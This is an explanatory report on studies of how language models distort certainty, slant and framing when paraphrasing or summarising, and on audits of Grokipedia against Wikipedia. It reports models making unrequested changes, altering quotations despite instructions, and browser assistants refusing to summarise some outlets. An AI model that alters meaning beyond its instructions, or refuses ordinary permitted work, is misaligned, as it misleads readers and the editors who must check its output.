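A language-model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each source with its rewrite without being told which was which. It rated on a five-point scale which text expressed the main finding with more certainty. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts favored different texts.

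Five models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times* and simplified the radiology sentences for patients.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Medicine, paraphrased | Medicine, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
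| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most models increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it. However, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama did both about equally often with the scientific findings, and Llama weakened the medical sentences more often than it strengthened them.

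The news rewrites had the highest rates, perhaps partly because journalism favours firm statements. Claude and Gemini adopted phrases such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". But when Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to human-written news texts about these findings, only 23.9 per cent differed in certainty from the original. The comparison is loose, because the journalists had other information and aims. News style also can't explain the shifts in the paraphrases, where the models had no reason to sound like a newspaper.

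People find these judgements difficult. When 129 people compared 240 of the pairs, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only about 0.25. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's ratings. The judge is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the average reader, but its rating of a single sentence is weak evidence. The direction of the shifts is more reliable than the exact rates, because random errors would produce about as many increases as decreases.

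By design, half of the medical sentences contained a word such as "suggests", which left more room for models to increase certainty. To allow for this, Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of uncertain and certain sentences. Models strengthened 25 to 30 per cent of the uncertain medical sentences, while all except Llama weakened fewer than 16 per cent of the certain ones.

Larger models didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7 per cent of the findings it rewrote as news, a lower rate than Claude Haiku's, but the full-sized GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the smallest version. Chance wasn't the cause either. Distortion became more common when Belem and colleagues removed most random variation by making the models always choose the most likely next word.

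Longer texts are closer to encyclopedia entries. When models paraphrased or summarised 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25 per cent of the claims that Belem and colleagues could match with the original, raising it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In full medical reports, the models changed only 2 to 5 per cent of sentences. Belem and colleagues haven't yet checked this version of their method against human ratings.

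They also told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty. This reduced distortion from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent for news rewrites. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, so they largely cancel out in an average even though the models still distorted about 40 per cent of the sentences.

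A strict fact check against the source should catch an increase in certainty, because a source that says the dam may have harmed fish doesn't support the statement that it did. It would miss a decrease in certainty, as it misses other weakened claims.

### Rewriting a rewrite

An encyclopedia that updates its entries with a model may rewrite the same text many times. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own previous paraphrase, up to five times in all, and compared every version with the original.

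Most of the distortion in the scientific findings occurred in the first paraphrase, with little change afterwards. In the medical sentences, increases in certainty accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. Decreases hardly became more common for any of the models, so repeated rewriting pushed the text towards greater certainty.

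One possible reason, Belem and colleagues suggest, is that the medical sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, which gave the models more to remove each time. If so, this would matter for encyclopedia entries on disputed subjects, which also contain many hedged and attributed claims.

An auditor who compares each version only with the one before it could miss this drift. Between the first and fifth paraphrases, the share of strengthened medical sentences grew by an average of 5 percentage points per round, which could look like random variation in a small sample. Comparing every later version with the earliest one would avoid the problem.

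### Asking for neutrality

Models also make unrequested changes when asked to remove bias, as Ashkinaze and colleagues found in experiments with models from 2023 and early 2024. The models were poor at spotting biased Wikipedia sentences (64 per cent correct at best), but GPT-4 was better at correcting them, removing 79 per cent of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed.

GPT-4 also changed much more than the editors did. Only 37 per cent of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed. It added or removed about 14 words per passage on average, compared with about 4 for the editors, and it added more than it removed, whereas the editors removed more than they added. With the simpler of two prompts, telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary raised the share of its deletions that matched the editors' from 37 to 47 per cent, but lowered the share of the editors'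 deletions that it also made from 77 to 67 per cent.

Some of the extra changes were improvements. One article said a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which sounds even more certain, while one of GPT-4's versions said the clinic "claims to treat" them. Other changes made the text worse. GPT-4 removed "noted" from a description of a photographer, but in one version it added a longer phrase that was just as flattering.

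When 147 online workers compared the two versions without knowing who had written them, they chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70 per cent of the time and as more fluent about 61 per cent. The workers were ordinary readers, and Wikipedia's editors might have chosen differently.

Requests to tone down a text can also reduce its certainty, the opposite of what models usually do. In their second experiment, Feroz and Kunst told the model o3-mini to make political news less emotional and closer to a conservative style while preserving all the facts. One headline made an accusation about President Trump's position on the Civil Rights Act. The model's version described the position as "viewed as permitting discrimination" without identifying who viewed it that way. The description below the headline said that the change "could permit" discrimination. The rewritten accusation is weaker, though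 the facts may be much the same.

Newer models still have trouble recognising slant. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models label 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the reference labels 48 per cent of the time, while guessing would score 33 per cent. The commercial models labelled too many articles centrist, so a slanted article could easily pass as neutral. Because this task differs from spotting biased sentences, the result doesn't show whether models have improved or got worse since 2024.

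### What summaries leave behind

Summarising gives a model more opportunities to change the framing than paraphrasing does. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and counted a change of label as a change of framing. For the reviews, the label changed in 14.5 to 16 per cent of summaries by three of the models and 34.5 per cent of those by the fourth, Phi-3-mini. For the interviews, the range was 21.9 to 26.2 per cent.

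This measure is crude because the label stays the same if a summary keeps a negative tone but blames someone else. Some of the changes could also be labelling errors, which would shift labels in both directions about equally often. Alessa and colleagues found close to this balance in the interviews, where Llama-3-8B's summaries went from negative to neutral in 8.9 per cent of cases and from neutral to negative in 8.0 per cent. In the reviews, the same model's summaries went from positive to neutral in 6.7 per cent of cases but from neutral to positive in only 2.3 per cent, so they do seem to have toned down the praise.

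Alessa and colleagues also measured whether summaries relied too much on the start of the source. They divided each source into thirds and calculated the cosine similarity between the summary and each third. A summary counted as biased towards the start if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. This was true of 5.4 to 7.6 per cent of the review summaries and 4.0 to 6.1 per cent of the interview summaries.

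That standard may be too strict, because writers often put their main point first and a good summary should reflect it. A set of human summaries would have shown how much emphasis on the opening is normal. In an encyclopedia, emphasizing the opening would mostly repeat the lead section's emphasis and make any slant there more influential.

All four of these models are now old, and most are small. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the assistants built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, which people were using in February and March 2026. They had the assistants summarise each of 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets, then used GPT-5.2 to rate the political slant of the articles and the summaries.

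Across the three browsers, an average of 28.3 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33.3 per cent of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, while 94.7 per cent of neutral articles received a neutral one. About 1,650 articles therefore lost some slant and about 440 gained some, an imbalance probably too large to come from labelling errors alone.

The summaries were calmer as well as more neutral. They toned down the anger in 56.1 per cent of the angry articles and introduced anger into only 2.3 per cent of the others. The difference was smaller for fear, which they reduced in 21.2 per cent of the articles that expressed it and introduced into 11.7 per cent of those that didn't.

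In the essay experiment, by contrast, models added emotional words, but they started from different texts. Political news often contains anger that a short summary leaves out, while a student's plain essay has little emotion to lose and gains adjectives. The studies also measured emotion differently. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words from a list, whereas Xia and colleagues had a model rate the whole text. An auditor therefore can't assume that models make text more emotional in every task. The two results are easier to reconcile if models pull different texts towards a similar tone.

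Kennedy and colleagues found a similar shift towards the political centre. They asked their nine models for faithful summaries of 1,000 articles, and Gemini 3 Pro rated the summaries. Even the best model, Grok 4, matched the article's reference label only 44.2 per cent of the time, and Gemini rated most of the mismatched summaries as centrist. But Gemini tended to rate ordinary articles as centrist too. Kennedy and colleagues compared its ratings of the summaries with the reference labels rather than with its own ratings of the articles, so some of the apparent shift may come from the judge. The browser study avoids this problem by using the same judge for the original text and the model's version.

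A summary can be calmer than its source without being fairer. Anger in an article can help readers judge how serious an event is, and the article's criticism of one side may be supported by good evidence. If a model summarised a report on cracks in a dam and removed the inspectors' alarm, readers might underestimate the danger.

### Habits with uneven results

A model can apply the same rule to both sides and still help one of them. Suppose a longer version of the dam entry contains ten hedged claims, eight about possible harm and two about possible benefits. A model that turned 30 per cent of hedged claims into flat statements, regardless of content, would on average strengthen 2.4 claims about harm and 0.6 about benefits. The entry would become more critical of Velm Power. An auditor who saw only the result would reasonably call it a shift against the company, but would be wrong to conclude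 that the model treated the two sides differently.

The same question applies to Xia and colleagues' results for the two American parties. The browsers softened 34.9 per cent of the articles favourable to the Democrats and 33.3 per cent of the unfavourable ones. For the Republicans, they softened 41.2 per cent of the 835 favourable articles but only 22.6 per cent of the 4,203 unfavourable ones. All three browsers showed this difference.

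Whether this hurts the Republicans depends on the measure. Before summarisation, unfavourable articles outnumbered favourable ones by 3,368. If we apply the softening rates and ignore the few summaries that gained a stance, the gap falls to about 2,760, so the coverage became less hostile overall. But the ratio of unfavourable to favourable items rose from 5.0 to about 6.6, so the remaining partisan coverage became more one-sided. An auditor should decide which measure matters before seeing the results.

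After reading a sample, Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference may simply reflect how the articles' writers express their views. For example, a writer may criticise a politician by reporting events, which a summary has to keep, and praise one through adjectives, which a summary can drop. This explanation fits Edge less well. Edge reduced the slant of 53 per cent of the right-leaning articles and 34 per cent of the left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two groups about equally. All three summarised the same articles, so something about Edge's model or instructions must contribute.

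Xia and colleagues also had to leave two right-wing outlets, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, out of the sample because the browsers consistently refused to summarise their pages. Comparing summaries can't detect such refusals.

Other studies have found slant more directly, though in older models. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, examined summaries of 20,344 articles on divisive American issues and found a consistent lean towards the Democrats in several models. *Fair or Framed?* (2025) reports a left-leaning bias in 10,850 news articles that seven models wrote from collections of opinions. The articles were rarely neutral, even when the opinions were evenly balanced. Models amplified the view they favoured when it was in the minority but otherwise followed the majority, a difference that a habit applied equally to all views can't explain.

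In the same study, the models altered 33 to 38 per cent of quotations so that supporters of a position seemed to oppose it, or the reverse, despite instructions not to distort them. These changes are factual errors, not framing shifts, and a check against the original quotations should find them. The articles were also newly written, so the rates may not apply to rewrites of an existing entry.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, had 13 open models summarise sets of articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The summaries gave too little space to centrist views and too much to partisan ones. This appears to be the reverse of the drift to the centre that Kennedy and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models, tasks and classifiers, so they don't necessarily conflict. A model could describe partisan views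 in moderate language and still give them most of the space.

Within each family of models, the medium-sized versions tended to be fairer than the largest. The order of the articles made no significant difference, so the reliance on a text's opening that Alessa and colleagues measured may not extend to sets of articles. Huang and colleagues also tried four prompts meant to reduce bias. These changed the balance of political views to varying degrees but hardly affected how positively or negatively the summaries treated particular people and organisations. The prompts also made the summaries mention fewer of the people and organisations in the sources, which an auditor who saw only the improved political balance would miss.

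### Why Wikipedia restricts model rewrites

English Wikipedia's editors now bar language models from most article writing, partly because models make unrequested changes. The rule, adopted on 20 March 2026, prohibits using models to generate or rewrite article content. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and the great majority supported the change. The previous guideline only prohibited using a model to create new articles from scratch, so it did not cover rewrites of existing ones.

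The rule has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to translate articles from another language edition and to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing. A person must review the suggestions, and the model must not add content of its own. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the policy's warning that models "can go beyond what you ask of them and change the meaning" so that the cited sources no longer support the text.

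The policy's main justification is that text from language models often violates Wikipedia's core content policies, which include the neutral point of view. Another reason, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, is that reports about such text had become more frequent and were overwhelming editors. Each unrequested change in a model's rewrite gives editors more to check.

German-language Wikipedia had adopted a broad ban a month earlier, with almost two-thirds of voters in support, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The policy still allows machine translation and lets editors use models to find errors and do research.

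The English exception for copyediting permits almost the same request that led Claude Haiku to reverse a student's reasoning. The safeguard is human review, which may work better here than in an outside audit because the reviewer wrote the original and knows what it meant. But authors can be too easily satisfied. In the experiment about money and happiness, people who relied heavily on a model said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without a model.

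The rule is also hard to enforce. According to heise online, Wikipedia warns that some people naturally write like language models, so style alone can't prove that an editor broke the rule.

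## What have audits of Grokipedia found?

xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Its language model, Grok, writes the entries and decides which corrections to accept. Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda", so readers had reason to expect a change of framing. Audits have since found that Grok copied many entries almost unchanged. The entries it rewrote, often on disputed subjects, tend to be further to the right than Wikipedia's. It is less clear how much of that difference is framing, because most of the audits also pick up added facts, different sources or the opinions of the people described.

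### An encyclopedia that keeps changing

Grokipedia started on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries, about an eighth as many as English Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of them by 30 October. They found that 56 per cent carried a notice crediting Wikipedia as the source. Grok had also copied some of the entries without a notice. For example, the entry on an Indian power station repeats a mistake from Wikipedia word for word ("Commissioned on 1996").

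By November, the encyclopedia had reached version 0.2 and passed a million entries. Readers could suggest edits for Grok to accept or reject, but by February 2026 Grok was making most of the suggestions itself, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Lawfare, a website about law and security, reports that a mass rewrite on 14 March broke the links between suggested edits and the passages they referred to, so some edits that Grok had accepted now appear as rejected.

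The reviews stopped six weeks later. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, traced the halt to around 24 April. According to a summary by PPC Land, a trade news site, they also found no changes to the text of entries after that date and 13,002 unresolved suggestions.

Grokipedia became active again at the end of September. A Turkish report, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), describes Grok rechecking entries and processing suggestions. In *Slopopedia lurches back*, the blogger Camestros Felapton (2026) noticed that entries now recorded deaths since April. These reports supersede the August findings, which Koch and Posztos relied on when they wrote in November that Grokipedia had not reviewed edits since April.

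Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, reports that many factual errors remain but credits the site with finding details in obscure parts of the internet. Fact-checking can address the errors, but a newly found detail may change an article's framing even if it is accurate.

### What Grok copied and what it rewrote

Triedman and Mantzarlis compared each entry with the Wikipedia article of the same title. They split both texts into overlapping passages of 250 tokens (words or parts of words), turned the passages into embeddings and measured how similar the best matches were. The average similarity was 0.90 for entries with the notice and 0.77 for those without.

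Grok was more likely to rewrite entries on disputed subjects. Among 2,056 entries on topics that Wikipedia classes as controversial, 93 per cent had no notice, compared with about 44 per cent of all entries. Their average similarity was 0.73, while that of other entries was 0.82. Grok also rewrote more of Wikipedia's best articles than of its short or unfinished ones.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, used the same notice to identify which articles were more likely to be rewritten. Those with many references were the most likely, and recent reverts, in which one Wikipedia editor undoes another's change, also raised the likelihood. Other things being equal, Grok more often left widely read articles unchanged. A random sample from the launch version would therefore consist largely of copies and show little framing shift, even if Grok had reframed every disputed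 subject.

In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) started with the 20,000 most-edited articles on English Wikipedia, of which 17,790 had a counterpart on Grokipedia. They compared each pair's vocabulary, phrases, meaning and style. The pairs fell into two groups, those with nearly identical articles and those with very different ones, so the averages describe neither group well. The average overlap in three-word phrases was 0.37, but individual pairs ranged from 0.005 to 1.

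*PNAS* published a later version of this study in May 2026. In that version, Grok had extensively rewritten 66 per cent of the entries, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026). The figure is higher than the 44 per cent without a notice in the full collection, probably because heavily edited articles are often about disputed subjects. The two studies also define a rewrite differently, one by the missing notice and the other by how much the text differs.

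Like other similarity scores, these don't show whom the changes favour. Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that their method can miss a single altered word or a switch from active to passive voice. Yasseri and Mohammadi say that their similarity scores don't measure ideological framing.

### A different choice of sources

Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia does for the same subjects, but a smaller share of them are reliable. Triedman and Mantzarlis judged reliability using Wikipedia editors' ratings of 880 websites.

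| Rating by Wikipedia's editors | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Blacklisted sites are rare in both encyclopedias, but 5.5 per cent of Grokipedia's entries cite at least one, compared with 0.6 per cent of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cites the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cites neither.

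Judging Grokipedia by a list from Wikipedia's editors could be unfair, so the study repeated the comparison with reliability scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. Sites in the upper part of that scale received 27.4 per cent of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3 per cent of Grokipedia's. The results therefore don't depend only on Wikipedia's standards, although neither list covers most of the sites the encyclopedias cite. Another possible source of bias is that Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data.

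One citation shows how a source can affect framing. On Musk's social network X, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. Grok's answer mentioned a food contamination scandal and ended by warning that some of its material was speculative. Grokipedia's entry on Verhofstadt then cited this conversation as the source for a sentence about the scandal's effect on public trust. Even if the sentence is accurate, it came from a request for damaging material, and its place in the entry's opening section makes it prominent.

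Yasseri and Mohammadi scored each cited news outlet for political leaning, averaged the scores for each entry and subtracted Wikipedia's average from Grokipedia's. The difference was close to zero for entries whose two texts were similar. In entries whose texts differed a great deal, Grokipedia's sources tended to be further right than Wikipedia's, although the outlets Grokipedia cited most in those entries still leaned left.

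The published study found the shift mainly in entries on religion, history, literature and art, according to Trinity College Dublin. An earlier draft, based on the same 17,790 pairs, found the largest shifts in religion, history, languages and business. The affected topics are therefore less certain than the overall pattern.

Citing sources with a different political leaning doesn't prove that the text leans the same way. An entry can cite a conservative newspaper for the date of a vote, or a liberal one for a quotation from a conservative. The earlier draft suggests the shift may be "a systematic decision by the creators", but says this is impossible to check because Grokipedia's prompts are secret.

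The shift could also result from how Grok searches. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, examined entries in February 2026 and found one that still displayed Grok's internal messages to its search tools. They also found entries that mixed up different people, including one that combined a politician with a basketball player. Both suggest that Grok looks up material while it writes. If so, it doesn't only reword Wikipedia, and a comparison of its entries with Wikipedia's will include many additions.

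### Praise, conflict and order

Hadad and colleagues examined the text of 395 widely read entries on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. They first looked at how each entry portrays relations between people, organisations and countries. A program reduced every sentence to an actor, an action and a target, and classified the relation as supportive, hostile or neutral. For example, a sentence in which Senator Mark Kelly credits Donald Trump with helping to arrange a deal became a supportive relation from Kelly to Trump.

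More than three-quarters of the actors compared had nearly the same balance of support and hostility in Grokipedia and Wikipedia. The larger changes involved a few people, such as the politician Marco Rubio and the commentator Candace Owens. This suggests that Grok mostly kept Wikipedia's account of who did what to whom.

But the method is poorly suited to detecting subtler shifts. By design, it ignores differences in wording, so it would treat a loaded verb and a plain one alike if they expressed the same relation. It includes only actors that appear in both encyclopedias, and it needs both an actor and a target to identify a relation. If a rewrite of the dam entry no longer mentioned who relocated the villagers, the program would find no relation in that sentence, so the comparison wouldn't record a change in how the entry portrays Velm Power.

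The study's other analysis comes closer to measuring framing. Hadad and colleagues used a small language model, gemma3:4b, to label whether each sentence in the lead sections praised someone and whether it focused on conflict. An entry's score for each label was the share of its lead sentences that received it. The two encyclopedias' scores were moderately correlated, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.65 depending on the subject and the label. The lowest correlations were for American politics.

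In the American politics entries that stand out most, Grokipedia's leads contained more praise and less conflict than Wikipedia's, although the paper's introduction describes Grokipedia's language as more focused on conflict. These entries include Trump, Rubio, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Pete Hegseth, Steve Bannon and Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. Among the entries related to conspiracy theories, the leads on Rudy Giuliani, Laura Loomer and Alex Jones also contained more praise.

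All of these examples come from the American right, but the study doesn't report average shifts for Republicans and Democrats. The correlations can't replace those averages, because the correlation would still be 1 if every lead gained the same amount of praise. Individual scores are also unstable in short leads, since changing one label in a five-sentence lead moves the score by 20 percentage points.

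Triedman and Mantzarlis also give two examples of entries on left-wing politicians. Grokipedia's introduction to the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal mentions a backlash after she called Israel a "racist state". The entry on Keir Starmer, then Britain's Labour prime minister, describes criticism of decisions not to prosecute when he was the country's chief prosecutor. Triedman and Mantzarlis had the impression that Grok often makes controversies more prominent, but they say more work is needed to establish this for the whole encyclopedia. They chose these two entries because the text was very different from Wikipedia's, so the examples may not be typical.

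*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia entries on six subjects that divide Americans: abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. A classifier trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles scored each sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Most entries in both encyclopedias leaned left on average, but Grokipedia's were further right on all six subjects. Its entries on cannabis and gun control leaned right, at about 0.6.

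Six entries are a small sample, however many sentences they contain. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all six would go the same way about 3 per cent of the time. The agreement among the six is reasonable evidence of a pattern across these subjects, but little evidence about the rest of the encyclopedia.

The classifier may also respond to the subject of a sentence instead of its slant. In the entries on gun control, it labelled a Grokipedia sentence about the Sandy Hook school shooting as left-leaning and a sentence about a Czech constitutional amendment on self-defence as right-leaning. The Sandy Hook sentence gives the number of deaths and mentions renewed calls for federal action. Neither sentence openly takes a side. Choosing to include these facts could still be a form of framing, but the score doesn't distinguish that from biased wording.

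Eibl and colleagues also tested whether each encyclopedia puts left-leaning or right-leaning sentences near the top of its articles. They took the first 18 per cent of the words, roughly the share of a web page that people read, and used a ranking score that approaches 1 when all the sentences of one kind come first. The two encyclopedias' scores differed by an average of 0.07 for left-leaning sentences and 0.28 for right-leaning sentences, which Grokipedia generally placed higher.

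A single subject with a difference of 0.73 accounts for much of that average, and the other five average about 0.19. Still, this is one of the few audit results about order. It also shows why the similarity scores can mislead. Eibl and colleagues and Triedman and Mantzarlis both found that the encyclopedias are most alike near the beginning of an entry, but the order of left-leaning and right-leaning sentences there can still differ.

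### Ratings from four language models

Vlahos and colleagues had language models rate whole entries for bias. They started with members of government from 177 countries and found 1,394 with suitable entries in both encyclopedias. They collected the texts on 26 March 2026, 12 days after the mass rewrite. Four models rated each entry on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to 2 (strongly biased in their favour).

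| Judge | Grokipedia entries rated biased | Wikipedia entries rated biased |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 65.3% |
| Grok 4 | 34.4% | 30.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 20.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.9% | 10.3% |
| Average | 39.0% | 29.7% |

All four judges found more bias in Grokipedia, but the averages depend heavily on Claude's ratings. Without those ratings, the averages fall to 23.7 per cent for Grokipedia and 17.9 per cent for Wikipedia, and the gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to 6. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size.

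Grok found less difference between the encyclopedias than the other judges did, but it still rated Grokipedia as less neutral. Vlahos and colleagues conclude that the bias must be in the text, since Grok detected it in text that Grok had produced. The result makes it unlikely that the difference in ratings comes from models favouring their own writing. But the judges could share other tendencies, such as rating wordy prose lower. A longer entry also gives a judge more chances to find a loaded sentence, and the analysis doesn't adjust for length.

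The judges agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40, though they seldom differed by more than one point. All four gave the same rating to 34 per cent of Wikipedia's entries but to only 14 per cent of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia's bias may be harder to judge, or the judges may agree more often when an entry is neutral. Vlahos and colleagues have not yet compared the ratings with those of human coders.

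The ratings also varied with the ideology of the politician's party. On Grokipedia, a party one standard deviation further right on economic policy was associated with a rating 0.22 points more favourable, while there was no significant link on Wikipedia. A party one standard deviation more supportive of LGBT equality was associated with a rating 0.10 points less favourable on Grokipedia but 0.08 points more favourable on Wikipedia.

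These are small differences on a five-point scale, and not all of them fit a simple left–right pattern. For example, Grokipedia was also more favourable to politicians whose parties were more committed to free elections and democratic norms.

The statistical model explained 22 per cent of the variation in ratings of Grokipedia and 6 per cent for Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues take this as evidence that ideology matters more on Grokipedia. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because the percentages also include variation explained by how strict each judge was, and Claude differed from the other judges more on Grokipedia. The separate results for economic policy and LGBT equality are better evidence.

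### Republicans, Democrats and the DeWine sentence

Koch and Posztos used their entailment classifier to measure how far each American politician's biography leans towards conservatives. They calculated the shift by subtracting the Wikipedia biography's lean from the Grokipedia biography's. In February 2026, 89 per cent of 572 Republican biographies had shifted to the right, compared with 53 per cent of 590 Democratic ones.

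Their main example is a pair of sentences about Mike DeWine signing Ohio's abortion law, of which only Grokipedia's calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". Grokipedia's sentence adds that a fetal heartbeat is typically detectable at around six weeks of pregnancy. That detail could favour critics of such laws, who often stress how early in pregnancy they apply, but a single score for the whole sentence can't show this.

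The lean of DeWine's full biography rises from 0.056 on Wikipedia to 0.182 on Grokipedia, close to the Republican average, which rises from 0.053 to 0.180. Because most sentences score close to 0 or 1, a rise of this size corresponds to about 13 more conservative-sounding sentences in every 100, after subtracting any increase in liberal-sounding ones.

The size of the shift depends on the politician's ideology. For 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, Koch and Posztos compared each biography's lean with a score that runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Each extra point on that scale raises the lean by 0.437 on Grokipedia and 0.210 on Wikipedia, so Grokipedia's line is about twice as steep. The difference between the two lines gives the expected shift:

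shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

| Voting score | Expected shift |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.07 |
| −0.3 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 |

Biographies of politicians with scores near −0.3 hardly move, so the leftward and rightward shifts among Democrats nearly cancel out.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. But their formula also shows a general move to the right, because a politician with a score of 0 has an expected shift of 0.07. A conservative with a score of 0.6 moves about three times as far as a liberal with a score of −0.6, whereas stretching alone would move both equally far. This doesn't prove that Grok favours conservatives, since a voting score of 0 isn't necessarily neutral.

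They also tested whether Grokipedia helps the candidates Musk supports. They compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least 100,000 dollars with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The average shift was 0.172 for the first group and 0.156 for the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With so few politicians, the test can't exclude an extra shift of up to about 0.07. It also wouldn't detect an instruction that affected all conservatives equally.

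### Where the audits agree and why they differ

| Audit | Text of Grokipedia collected | Entries compared | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triedman and Mantzarlis | October 2025 | 883,858 | Similarity of text, reliability of sources |
| Yasseri and Mohammadi | Version 0.1 | 17,790 | Similarity of text, leaning of sources |
| Hadad and colleagues | October–November 2025 | 395 | Relations between actors, praise and conflict in leads |
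| Eibl and colleagues | November–December 2025 | 6 | Leaning and order of sentences |
| Vlahos and colleagues | March 2026 | 1,394 | Neutrality ratings |
| Koch and Posztos | February and November 2026 | 1,162 and 1,614 | Apparent politics of the author |

The audits agree that Grokipedia differs most from Wikipedia on politics and other disputed subjects. In audits that measure political direction, Grokipedia is usually to the right of Wikipedia on average. This agreement is useful evidence because the audits' methods have different weaknesses. For example, a classifier may mistake a politician's opinions for the author's, but that error wouldn't affect the finding that Grokipedia cites more right-leaning news outlets.

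The first audits' figures for length no longer describe the current Grokipedia. Vlahos and colleagues found that the average entry on the politicians they studied had shrunk from about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 by March 2026. The first audits' findings about order and praise may also be out of date, since cutting more than half of a text can change which facts stand out.

The political shift in American biographies has lasted longer. Koch and Posztos measured biographies of the same people in February and November, and the average shift went from 0.126 to 0.125 for Republicans and from 0.001 to 0.000 for Democrats. The mass rewrite in March and the restart in September left these averages almost unchanged, though individual biographies may have moved. The February result is therefore unlikely to have come from a temporary state of the encyclopedia.

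Two audits seem to contradict each other because they use different baselines. Eibl and colleagues found that Grokipedia mostly leans left on a scale learned from newspapers, while Koch and Posztos found that it shifts Republicans to the right relative to Wikipedia. An entry can be left of the newspapers' midpoint and still be right of Wikipedia's version. Wikipedia's coverage of American politics leans modestly left, so a shift to the right of it is not necessarily a distortion.

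The audits also differ on liberal politicians. Koch and Posztos found that the biographies of the most liberal Democrats move left, while Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia is less favourable to politicians from socially liberal parties. The audits used different samples and scales of ideology, but both results could be true even of the same entry. If Grok gave more space to a politician's progressive views and the controversies they caused, a classifier might rate the author as more liberal while a judge rated the portrayal as less favourable.

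### Which results show framing?

The clearest evidence of a framing shift comes from individual passages. In DeWine's biography, Grok introduced one side's name for its own cause. Wikipedia's entry on media bias in the United States begins with a history from the partisan newspapers of the eighteenth century to the internet, while Grokipedia's defines the subject as an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in the coverage of major outlets. Triedman and Mantzarlis present this comparison as an example and warn that their sample of such entries is too small to generalise from.

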